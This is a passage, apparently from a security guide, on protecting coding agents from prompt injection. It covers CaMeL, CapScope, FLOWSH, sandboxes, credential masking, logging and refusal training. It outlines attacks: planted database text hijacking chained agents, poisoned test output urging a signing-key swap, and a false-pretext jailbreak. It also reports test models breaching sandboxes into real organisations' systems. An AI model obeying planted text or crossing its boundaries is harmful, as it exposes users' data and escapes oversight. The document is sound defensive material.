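CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it offers little protection if the user pastes in hostile text. It also cannot check whether the quarantined model's summary of a document is true. And someone has to write and maintain the policies. This worries Willison, who still finds such rules difficult after two decades of work on application security.

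CaMeL's labels can also miss leaks of secret information. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a value only if a secret condition holds. CaMeL labels the value as secret if the program changes it, but otherwise leaves it unlabelled, even though the unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Repeated attempts can leak more, because whether a policy blocks each attempt also reveals information. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used a computer proof checker to prove that its tracking rules are sound. Their agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

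CaMeL's protection can fail completely when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The coordinator inserted text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request. A sentence planted in the database therefore became a trusted instruction, and the messaging agent sent private data to an outsider. The agents ran without data policies because the experiment tested whether outside text could change the plan.

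The group's repair sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the values. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and none with the repair. Agents completed fewer tasks with the repair, though the drop was smaller for stronger models. The low figure for separate protection shows that most of the benchmark's attacks did not exploit this gap, so it is not evidence that separate protection would stop an attacker who knew about the gap.

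### Why open-ended coding is the hard case

In the earlier example of the failing tests in auth.ts, nobody could know which line was wrong until the agent had read the error messages. A planning model could still write a fixed plan: run the tests, open the files that the errors mention, ask a quarantined model for an edit, apply it and run the tests again. Planted text could not add a step to this plan. But the edit comes from a model that has read untrusted files, and the next step runs the edited code. The value that an attack corrupts can therefore be a program, rather than the address or sentence it would be in an email assistant.

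Most real jobs also need steps that nobody could list in advance. An error may require installing a missing library, changing a setting or searching the documentation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic limit of planning without looking at the untrusted data, because the planner cannot know the necessary steps if they are written in that data.

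The approach can be extended to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a much larger program, with branches for everything it expects might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. On a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still use misleading screens to steer the agent down a harmful branch that was already in the plan. Debugging is also harder to plan for in this way, because the cause of a bug is harder to foresee than a cookie banner.

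*AgentDyn* (2026) gives further evidence that unpredictable tasks are harder to protect. It tested five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks in which circumstances change more. With most defences, agents still completed over half the AgentDojo tasks. On the new tasks, every defended agent built on GPT-4o completed far fewer than GPT-4o did with no defence.

For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider requiring user approval and allowing only trusted sources, but the safest design they suggest keeps the agent from reading third-party code directly. A quarantined model reads the code and gives the agent only a formal list of its functions and their inputs, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. A planted instruction is unlikely to survive that conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and worked examples, which are often the reason for reading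 documentation.

Fernhill could handle its public bug reports this way. A quarantined model would turn each report into a form with the software version, the affected page (chosen from a list) and the error code. A developer could then ask the laptop agent to look at report 212 without exposing the agent to the stranger's words. The form would be enough for "the booking page returns error 500", but not for a customer's explanation of how changing time zones twice loses a reservation. A developer would have to read that report and describe the problem to the agent in their own words.

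### Coding agents with permissions fixed in advance

Another approach lets the agent read the project but fixes beforehand what it may do. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system built on the open-source coding agent Pi. CapScope first makes a separate call to a model that sees only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. The model predicts which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. Ordinary software checks the prediction and sets it as a fixed limit for the whole task. The permissions are stored outside the prompt, so later text cannot alter them.

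CapScope then divides the permissions among several agents. In the group's example, poisoned test output contains an instruction to replace a signing key in the source code with one the attacker knows. The agent that runs the tests reads this instruction but has no permission to edit source files, and the agent that can edit them does not read it. A single set of permissions for the whole task would have allowed the edit, because fixing the bug requires changes to the source code.

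Bouras and colleagues tested five repair tasks in Python, with planted instructions in five places, including the project's documentation, source code and test output. The planted action ran in 33 to 47 of 75 attempts under three less specific permission schemes, and in 3 of 75 under CapScope. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, while the other schemes completed 68 to 72. This loss is much smaller than CaMeL's, though five tasks are too few to show that the result would hold for larger projects.

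CapScope's protection is also narrower. If the agent that edits the source code reads a hostile comment in a file it is allowed to change, it can still make a harmful edit there. An agent allowed to run the tests can run whatever code they contain, so the system still needs a sandbox. CapScope does not try to keep data secret, so an agent can read a permitted file and copy its contents into another. The first model reads file names before the permissions are fixed, and the group did not test hostile names. The Windsurf flaw described earlier suggests that this is worth testing.

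### Following data through the command line

FLOWSH, by Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, brings labels like CaMeL's to the command line. This is harder than labelling an email, because one short command can start several programs that open many files. FLOWSH does not try to predict what a command will do. It runs the command in a sandbox, records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels:

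command's label = prompt's label ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of servers contacted

The symbol ⊔ means the result takes on every restriction on its inputs. If any input is untrusted, the command becomes untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may receive something made from both.

FLOWSH holds changes to files in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows. It checks each network request before it leaves, because a sent request can't be undone. In the tests, an untrusted command could change only the project folder and a temporary folder, and could send private data only to someone entitled to read it. Anything else needed approval. Files keep their labels between sessions, so notes an agent wrote after reading a hostile web page are still marked untrusted the next day.

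The group tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and ran separate attacks on office tasks such as handling email and sorting bug reports. They assumed the attacker fully controlled the model's output from the moment it read the planted text, so the attack results don't depend on the model's own ability to resist that text. The table compares FLOWSH with three sandboxes and with a simpler system that labels every command's output as untrusted and private.

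| System | Terminal-Bench tasks completed, nobody to approve | Successful attacks, nobody to approve | Approval requests per completed Terminal-Bench task, with an approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 77.9% | 51 of 51 | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 64.8% | 3 of 39 | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 2.2% | 0 of 39 | 0 |
| Simple labels | 21.3% | 0 of 32 | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 61.8% | 0 of 40 | 0.4 |

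The approval figures are calculated as if each system requested approval before every action it cannot guarantee to be safe. FLOWSH requested approval far less often than the other systems that got much work done, and with an approver it completed 67.8% of the coding tasks. The test used an ideal approver that never allowed an attack, and a tired developer is unlikely to be as reliable.

Each command took 0.4 to 1 second under FLOWSH, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens. FLOWSH also ends every program when its command finishes. This caused 21 of the 267 coding runs with an approver to fail, because they needed a program such as a server to keep running in the background.

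The coding result depends heavily on how Kim and colleagues labelled the data. For Terminal-Bench, they marked the project's files as trusted and public, which suits a company's own open-source code better than a library a developer has just downloaded. In the office-type tasks, FLOWSH completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, even without an approver. When a task needed both untrusted and private data, it completed 6 of 27 runs without an approver and 21 of 27 with the ideal approver. A Fernhill developer who points the agent at an unfamiliar library, on a laptop full of private code, is giving it this last kind of task.

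The tests also treated package registries as trusted, although the malicious Nx packages came through one. Fernhill could label registries as untrusted, but tasks that install something would then trigger more approval requests. Code can also lose its label when it moves to another machine. If an untrusted command writes a file to the project folder, FLOWSH marks the file as untrusted on that laptop. But Git does not record the mark, so if a developer accepts the change and sends it to the booking site, the live server receives the file without the mark.

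## Limiting what generated code can reach, and noticing misuse

Fixed plans and data labels make it harder for outsiders to choose an agent's actions through the text it reads. But a coding agent still has to run code that a model wrote after reading files outsiders may have written or changed. A cautious owner therefore assumes that someone has already misled the model, and asks what the model's code could reach. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code from an agent can use whatever files, credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and network connections its environment has.

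On a Fernhill laptop, the agent runs under the developer's account, so the code it generates can reach the keys to the cloud account, every other project on the disk and any saved logins. David C advises designers to rely mainly on limits that ordinary software enforces, because those limits work regardless of what the model has read.

### Separate accounts and read-only access

An agent fixing a date on a booking page needs access to only one project and a test database. If it uses a developer's account, any hostile code it runs also gets every permission the developer has accumulated. A separate account with least privilege, limited here to that project and database, prevents this.

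Six government agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with access only to the data and operations it needs, for only as long as it needs them. Their guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. Sharing a login causes a similar problem. If the agent uses Ana's account and a record disappears, the log doesn't show whether Ana or the agent deleted it.

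Separate accounts take work to set up, and the first attempt usually leaves out a permission the agent needs. That mistake shows up quickly because the agent's action is refused. Excess permissions produce no error, so Fernhill would have to compare the account's permissions with what it has done and remove the ones it hasn't used. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because it could keep using access after someone has withdrawn it.

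Some jobs, such as explaining a bug or summarising a log, need no permission to change anything. For these, read-only access stops a model from altering or deleting data, including in accidents like the one at PocketOS. It does not prevent leaks or overloading, as the Baidu tests showed. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a built-in read-only profile in Codex that lets the agent inspect a project without editing it.

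The agent can't fix anything in read-only mode, so Fernhill might use one session in that mode to find a fault and a second, with write access to one project, to repair it. Someone should also try a harmless write from the agent's account before relying on the limit. Otherwise, if the account can write, no one will notice the mistake until something is changed.

### Credentials that expire or stay out of reach

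A stolen password works until somebody changes it. The Nx attackers were still using stolen tokens days after npm removed the malicious packages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore advise replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is done. A thief then has minutes or hours to use a stolen one, though that may be long enough for an automated attack.

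Never giving the agent the credential is safer still. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, a separate program outside the sandbox keeps the user's GitHub token and issues more limited credentials for use inside, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

Claude Code can do something similar on a developer's own machine, which Anthropic calls masking:

1. The owner lists a token and the addresses that may receive it.
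2. Claude Code gives each sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the token, and the command puts the placeholder in its request.
3. A proxy (a program that relays network traffic) runs outside the sandbox. It swaps in the real token only if the request is going to one of the listed addresses.

Hostile code that copies the placeholder can't use it elsewhere. But while the code runs, it can still send requests to the listed address with the token's full authority. If the token can delete the company's repositories, masking won't stop the code from deleting them, so the token still needs narrow permissions.

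Masking also has practical drawbacks. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic, using a setting Anthropic labels experimental. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file entirely, so any tool that signs in with that file stops working in the sandbox. The owner can mask just part of a file by describing what the secret looks like, but if the description matches nothing, commands can by default read the real file. Anthropic suggests having the agent display the file to confirm that the secret no longer appears.

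The most common failure with short-lived credentials is a login error halfway through a long task. Theft is harder to notice because it may appear only in the records of the service that accepts the credential, as a request from an unfamiliar address or an attempt to use the credential after the task has finished.

### Limits on files and network traffic

File limits stop hostile code from reading private data elsewhere on the machine and from altering programs or settings that other software will use later. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user adds. Even in those folders, it blocks changes to the files Claude Code loads its own settings and code from, because a command might edit them to give itself more permissions.

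The limits on reading are much looser. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the owner has to name them or turn on a setting that blocks home folders.

Some tools fail in a sandbox with "Operation not permitted" because they need to write outside the permitted folders. Even an ordinary Git merge can fail if it has to replace a protected file. A developer under pressure may exempt the tool from the sandbox, which gives it the developer's full access. Anthropic recommends permitting just the extra folder the tool needs instead.

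Network limits stop code from sending data out or downloading additional hostile code. They would have blocked the downloaded command in the 0DIN demonstration, unless it came from an allowed address. According to OpenAI, Codex's default sandbox on a developer's machine keeps network access off until the user enables it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that, within the company, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects Codex to need and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

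Without network access, an agent can't install a missing library or look up documentation. Most database programs also can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even when the address is on the allowed list, because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. The usual workaround is to run the command outside the sandbox, which also removes the limits on file access. If the allowed list is too broad, the agent's work goes smoothly, and an odd upload in the proxy's records may be the only trace of a leak.

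Limits on file access and network traffic are each weak without the other. If Fernhill restricts only file access, the agent must still be able to read the project, so hostile code can send the company's private source code to any address on the internet. Under Claude Code's default reading rules, it can also send the developer's keys. If Fernhill restricts only network traffic, hostile code can't send the keys out directly, but it can change a startup file or an installed program that later runs outside the sandbox with a normal internet connection. Anthropic built its sandbox around both limits for this reason.

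Data can also leak through an address the agent is allowed to reach. Fernhill's agent may need GitHub, where an attacker can also open an account. Claude Code's proxy filters by site name and does not normally inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub may let data escape. The agent should not be able to read any secret that must not leak.

Files can also carry harm out of a sandbox. In July 2026, Pillar Security reported that agents in four popular coding tools could write files inside their sandboxes that trusted programs outside would then act on (The Next Web, *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*). A project folder that an agent has edited therefore needs to be checked before other software opens it.

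### What coding agents leave open by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it works only through Windows Subsystem for Linux. It covers only the terminal commands the agent runs. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. In the current default mode, a classifier decides whether to allow that and reviews any new network addresses a command needs. So a language model may be deciding on exceptions to a boundary that was not supposed to depend on one. In the mode that skips approval altogether, Claude Code reruns the command outside the sandbox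 without asking and lets sandboxed commands connect to addresses that are not on the allowed list, unless the owner has changed further settings.

A project can also contain settings that loosen the sandbox, which is a risk when the project comes from a stranger. Organisations can close most of these gaps through central settings that require the sandbox, prevent Claude Code from starting without it, forbid reruns outside it and lock the list of addresses. These settings also make Claude Code ignore any project settings that would loosen the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project could switch reruns outside the sandbox back on even if the developer's own settings had switched them off.

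Codex starts with tighter limits, but a user can switch to what OpenAI calls "full access", which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. A company that believes its developers use the standard settings should check their machines, since a developer may have switched to full access months ago to get past an error.

Confining an agent can also save time. Commands that stay inside a sandbox need fewer approvals, so developers can leave the agent working for longer. But the strictest sandbox that Kim and colleagues tested prevented almost all coding work, which developers are unlikely to tolerate for long.

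### Disposable machines

A command sandbox shares the computer with everything else the developer does. Anthropic compares it with wider boundaries that also contain the agent's file tools, hooks and connected programs:

| Approach | What it isolates | Effort to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | Terminal commands and the programs they start | Minimal or low |
| Whole-process sandbox | The agent and everything it starts | Low, but Anthropic still calls it a research preview |
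| Container | The development environment, which shares the core of the host's operating system | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system | High |
| Cloud session | A complete operating system on the provider's computers | None, but needs a subscription |

Anthropic does not consider its command sandbox sufficient for unattended work. A virtual machine provides the strongest separation between the agent and the host laptop, because an attacker would have to break out of a complete operating system to reach the laptop.

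Fernhill could start a fresh virtual machine or container for each task and delete it afterwards. That prevents a hostile program, an altered setting or a poisoned note from surviving into the next task. It also keeps tasks separate, which OpenAI recommends when users or jobs must not share data.

Deleting the machine does not reverse effects outside it, such as a sent message, a stolen key or a change to the project's shared code. Each new machine also takes time to start and needs its tools reinstalled. Fernhill has to copy the logs elsewhere before deleting a machine, or the evidence will be lost. The main failure is that something persists by accident, usually through a shared folder or a stored copy of downloaded packages. A simple test is to leave a harmless file in one session and check whether it appears in the next.

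With all these approaches, an agent that can reach the network may still leak whatever it can read, and an agent that can write to the real project folder can still damage the code there. The approaches also don't stop the agent from sending prompts and files to the company that runs the model.

### The same attack on two set-ups

Suppose Fernhill considers two ways to run the same coding agent.

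| | Developer's full permissions | Confined |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The developer's own | Its own, limited to the booking project |
| Booking data | The live database, with permission to change it | A read-only copy with invented bookings |
| Credentials | Cloud keys and saved logins on the laptop | A one-hour token, kept outside the machine, that can only propose changes to this project |
| Files | Everything the developer can open | A fresh copy of the project |
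| Network | Any address | The project's repository, the model provider and a company-run store of approved packages |
| Machine | The developer's everyday laptop | A virtual machine that Fernhill deletes after each task |

A stranger submits a false error report, much as in Tenet's demonstration. A developer asks the agent to fix the error, and the agent runs the stranger's program. The program is meant to steal keys and private code, delete bookings and stay on the machine.

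With full permissions, the code finds the cloud keys and sends them to the attacker along with the source code. It deletes the hotels' bookings, because the developer's login allows that. Then it installs a copy of itself that starts whenever the developer turns on the laptop. Fernhill must assume that the attacker has everything the developer could open. The logs are little help in working out what happened, because they record all of it as the developer's activity.

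In the confined set-up, Fernhill copies the report onto the virtual machine before the agent starts, and the agent runs the same program. The program finds no keys, and it can't send the source code because the attacker's address is not on the list. The proxy records the attempt. The database blocks the deletion of the bookings, which are invented anyway. When the task ends, Fernhill deletes the machine and the program with it.

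The attacker's best remaining option is to put harmful code in the proposed fix. The token allows the agent to submit the fix, and if the reviewer misses the harmful code, it will run on the live server beside the real bookings. The attacker might also find a way to send data through one of the allowed services. Confinement has prevented an immediate disaster, because the attacker now has to fool a reviewer or find another flaw.

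It also makes some work slower. Developers must wait for a machine to start, and someone has to keep the invented bookings realistic. A person may have to reproduce a fault that occurs only with one hotel's unusual records. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a company whose laptops store credentials for its customers' data.

### When there is no attacker

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), having reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had reached real systems belonging to three organisations.

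In all of these tests, the models were trying to complete the security exercises that the companies had given them, and no outsider had planted instructions. In Anthropic's case, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a connection open.

The exercises asked the models to break into systems, which Fernhill does not ask of its agent. Both companies had also relaxed their safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse and had switched off the classifiers that normally block risky activity. Anthropic ran its tests without its usual classifiers and monitoring, though the models still had their ordinary safety training. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how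 often a released coding agent would do the same.

The incidents show why isolation matters even if every instruction is honest. A model working hard on a legitimate task can treat a boundary as one more obstacle, or fail to recognise that it has crossed one. The models' judgement was not a dependable substitute for isolation. Anthropic's newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest of the three continued. Anthropic notes that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

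Anthropic's test environment had an open connection that nobody had noticed, whereas OpenAI's models got past limits that were in place. Fernhill can check for open connections by having the agent try a harmless connection to an address that should be off limits, before each new set-up goes into use and again after updates. Anthropic says careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped.

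Guarding against a model that gets past working limits takes more than one barrier. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio said that if safety depends entirely on the test environment, the environment becomes the vulnerability. An agent that escapes a sandbox but finds no useful credentials can do much less than one that finds a developer's cloud keys.

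### What to record and what to look for

A log is useful only if it covers the agent's actions and the agent cannot change it. David C suggests recording enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything that enters and leaves the model and its use of tools and other services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest also recording changes to the agent's identity and permissions, and what each tool retrieved. Fernhill could use that last record to trace a harmful command to the bug report or web page that prompted it.

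The agencies recommend giving agents no permission to write to logs and having a person approve any request to delete logs. In one of their examples, someone asks a maintenance agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

It also helps to keep records that don't come from the agent, such as the proxy's list of connections and the database's list of queries, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may not mention doing so in its summary. The chatbot on the job site didn't mention that it had changed a user's email address, but the database's log would still have shown the change.

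Full logs are long and repetitive, and they contain whatever private data the agent has read. Fernhill should restrict who can open them, but it shouldn't delete them too soon. Anthropic found its incidents in late July, and the earliest dated from April, so a company that kept its logs for 30 days could not have found that one. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the activity, but Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Anthropic thinks it would have found the problem sooner if it had monitored its test logs in real time.

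Most warning signs also have harmless explanations:

| Sign | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|
| Repeated refused connections or failed tool calls | An expired token or a mistyped address |
| The agent opens credential files that its task does not require | A search through a whole folder |
| The agent tries to change its own settings or run commands outside the sandbox | A tool that does not work inside it |
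| The agent's summary disagrees with the system's own records | An ordinary mistake by the model |
| Someone uses a credential after the job has ended, or from a new address | A delayed background job |
| Computing costs rise suddenly | A large or badly described task |

Failed calls deserve more attention than they usually get. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a run of failures may be an attack in its early stages. Fernhill could also leave a fake key on the agent's machine. No real task needs it, so any attempt to log in with it is strong evidence of a compromise.

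Software can respond to some signs of misuse faster than a person can. The agencies suggest rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For internet-facing services, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are approved in advance, narrow in scope and reversible. The same limits make sense for agents. Pausing a session and suspending its token meets them, because a false alarm then wastes only a few minutes' work. Deleting the machine can't be reversed, and it would also destroy evidence.

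### After a suspected compromise

The order of the response matters, because a running agent can undo repairs and a stolen key can let the attacker back in.

1. **Stop the agent.** Fernhill should end the session and everything it started, including background programs and other agents, and disconnect the machine from the network. It should also switch off whatever starts the agent automatically, or the next bug report may start it again. The machine's disk and logs need to stay intact. Nobody should ask the same session to explain or clean up the damage, since the hostile text is still in its prompt.

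2. **Revoke the credentials.** This means every credential the agent's code could have read, including those with no sign of misuse in the logs. Someone should do it from a different, clean machine, then check with each service whether anyone has used the old ones. In the confined set-up, there is one short-lived token to cancel. With full permissions, the list includes everything on the developer's laptop, and Fernhill may not have a complete record of what was there.

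3. **Inspect what the agent wrote.** The search should cover source code, proposed changes, settings, rules files, notes for later sessions, messages and database records. Because other programs may act on files from the sandbox, the reviewer should open them as plain text on an isolated machine. If the agent reached anyone else's systems, Fernhill should tell the owners promptly. Anthropic stopped its security tests on the first day of its review, identified all three incidents the next day and began notifying the affected organisations three days after that.

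4. **Rebuild.** A fresh machine is safer than one that somebody has tried to clean, since a hidden program may survive the cleaning. Fernhill should restore code and data from before the compromise, which may be earlier than the day it noticed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises keeping backups that are recent and tested, and that intruders can't read, alter or delete. Before the agent starts work again, Fernhill also has to close the route the hostile text took, or remove the permission that made it dangerous.

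The agencies advise testing these procedures before an incident. Fernhill could announce, as a drill, that an agent's token has leaked, and time how long the team takes to find out which systems the token could access.

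## Refusals, filters and approval of commands

A sandbox limits the damage that a harmful command can do. Other checks make it less likely that a model will write such a command, or that the harness will run it. They rely on the judgement of a model or a person, so each of them sometimes fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes training and classifiers, which affect what an agent tends to do, from a sandbox, which affects what it is able to do.

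*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups defences for coding agents by where they act in the loop between the model and its tools. The table applies the same grouping to the checks Fernhill could use.

| Check | When it acts | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | While the model writes its response | A harmful request that looks like ordinary work |
| Ranking instructions, marking untrusted text | While the model processes the prompt | Planted text that seems to serve the user's request |
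| Filter on tool results | After a tool returns text, before the model acts on it | Hostile text that doesn't resemble an attack |
| Approval | After the model requests an action, before the harness carries it out | A harmful action that looks routine, or one that nobody reads |

### Refusing malicious requests

After its initial training, a language model will continue a request for malware much as it continues a request for a recipe. Developers change this with further training, commonly by having people compare two responses to the same request and training the model to make the preferred kind of response more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal to working malware, and a useful answer to a needless refusal, the model learns roughly which requests to refuse. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating, using a written set of principles.

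A company that rents a model through a provider's service can't do this training itself. If a company runs its own model, it can undo the training by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as Wu and colleagues point out. Fernhill should therefore test refusals again if it fine-tunes a model to write SQL.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a test of refusals in Claude Code. The test used 61 malicious requests, including requests for malware and for software that monitors someone without their consent, and 61 permitted requests on sensitive subjects, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the extra filters that a released product may have.

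| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% |

Opus 5 failed to refuse about one malicious attempt in nine, though this figure doesn't show how many of those attempts produced working malware. Sonnet 5 refused slightly more, but the difference is equivalent to only two of the 61 requests. Sonnet 5 also completed noticeably fewer of the permitted requests, which would annoy a team testing its own website.

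The boundary is hard to draw because much security work is dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders need the same techniques. A login page's owner and a thief could use the same words to ask for its weak point. Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, which a program's owner normally has. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies ship to customers, because attackers more often work from those. Anthropic accepts that this also blocks some harmless work. The rule also doesn't stop attackers who study open-source code, since anyone can download it.

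A separate system enforces these limits on security work. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. Security professionals can apply for an exemption, and the application gives Anthropic evidence about who is asking, which the request alone can't provide.

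Attackers exploit this uncertainty by lying about their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked attacker who asked Google's Gemini model to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already compromised. Gemini refused, but when the attacker claimed the work was part of a security competition, it gave help that was useful for an attack. The same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and says it has since strengthened the model and its classifiers.

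Models may also run harmful commands without recognising the harm. Wu and colleagues asked agents built on six models to run malicious code, and without added defences the agents complied with 46% to 80% of the requests. One reason may be that a command to encrypt or upload files can also be part of a backup.

The group then wrote detailed security rules and placed them in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The rules reduced the average success rate for harmful commands from 67.4% to 43.6%. They had a larger effect on requests to write malware, whose average severity score fell from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale. The agents almost never refused an ordinary programming task on safety grounds, although the group did not test whether they could still finish those tasks. The rules were less effective against harmful commands when the model was asked to play a character.

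For Fernhill, refusals help most when someone openly asks for something harmful, or when planted text is as blatant as the instruction in jqwik that Claude Code detected. They protect much less against an attacker who can split a harmful job into harmless-looking requests.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware contacts a language model while it runs and uses the model's output as part of its code. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw this for the first time in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator and prompted an open model, hosted on Hugging Face, to write commands to collect documents and information about the computer. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

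Other examples from that year were less developed. The PROMPTFLUX malware prompted Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but parts of the program were unfinished, and it could not yet compromise a victim's machine.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, malware that prompted Gemini to write code for the next stage of an infection. On its own, the request was for a short program of a kind many developers write, so there was little reason for Gemini to refuse it. The harm came from how the malware used the code. Google suspected that one person or a small group was still testing HONESTCUE. It had not seen state-backed groups gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

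By May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described PROMPTSPY, which gives an attacker control of an Android phone. The malware sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model, which returns the places to tap or swipe, so the attacker doesn't need to write separate instructions for every app. Google disabled the accounts behind it and found no apps containing it on Google Play. But the operators can send the malware new access keys, so it could resume after a provider cancels the old ones.

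These cases don't show how common such malware is. Google's reassuring judgement also dates from February and may no longer hold, given that Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its November update *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

A provider can refuse a request or close an account, but a victim has to stop this malware like any other. The malware still has to get onto a machine, find something valuable and send it out. Fernhill's confined machine might not prevent malware from contacting a model, because the model provider is on the list of allowed addresses, but it would leave the malware very little to steal.

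### Ranking instructions by source

Refusal training deals with requests that are harmful whoever makes them, but many planted instructions would be acceptable if they came from the user. A developer might reasonably tell a model to "send the test results to this address", while the same instruction in a web page is an attack. To resist it, the model has to consider where the instruction came from.

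Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI described a way to train models to prioritize instructions by their source in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that a tool returns. They trained the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had not seen the instruction if they conflicted. For simplicity, they assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in text from tools and web pages.

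That assumption suits an assistant that summarises web pages better than it suits a coding agent. When a developer asks an agent to get a new project running, the agent has to follow the project's setup notes, which a stranger may have written, so it can't ignore every instruction in them. It must instead judge whether each instruction serves the developer's request, and attackers can write instructions that appear to serve it. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, the most successful planted text was an error message that seemed to explain how to fix the agent's problem.

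The training also depends on the model's ability to track who wrote what, and the role-tag tests by Ye and colleagues suggest that this ability is weak.

### Marking untrusted text

A developer who can't retrain the model can change how untrusted text looks, a technique Microsoft researchers call spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each, ordinary software alters the text before adding it to the prompt, and the developer tells the model in the system prompt not to follow any instructions in text altered that way.

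- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the untrusted passage. An attacker who learns or guesses the marker can include it in the planted text, so that the passage seems to end early.
- **Datamarking** puts a marker between all the words. "The booking page is slow" might become "The^booking^page^is^slow". Every part of the passage then carries a sign of its origin, including any instruction in the middle.
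- **Encoding** converts the whole passage into another form, such as a simple cipher, which the model has to decode as it works. The planted instruction no longer looks like an instruction, but weaker models make mistakes when decoding.

Spotlighting is cheap and works with a rented model. The software can also choose a new marker for each session, so the marker is hard for an attacker to imitate. Spotlighting is less convenient for code. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line affect what a program does, so the agent has to restore them correctly before it edits a marked file.

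Like role tags, all three versions work only if the model obeys the rule that goes with them. Wu and colleagues make the same point about security instructions in prompts generally.

### Filters on what the agent reads

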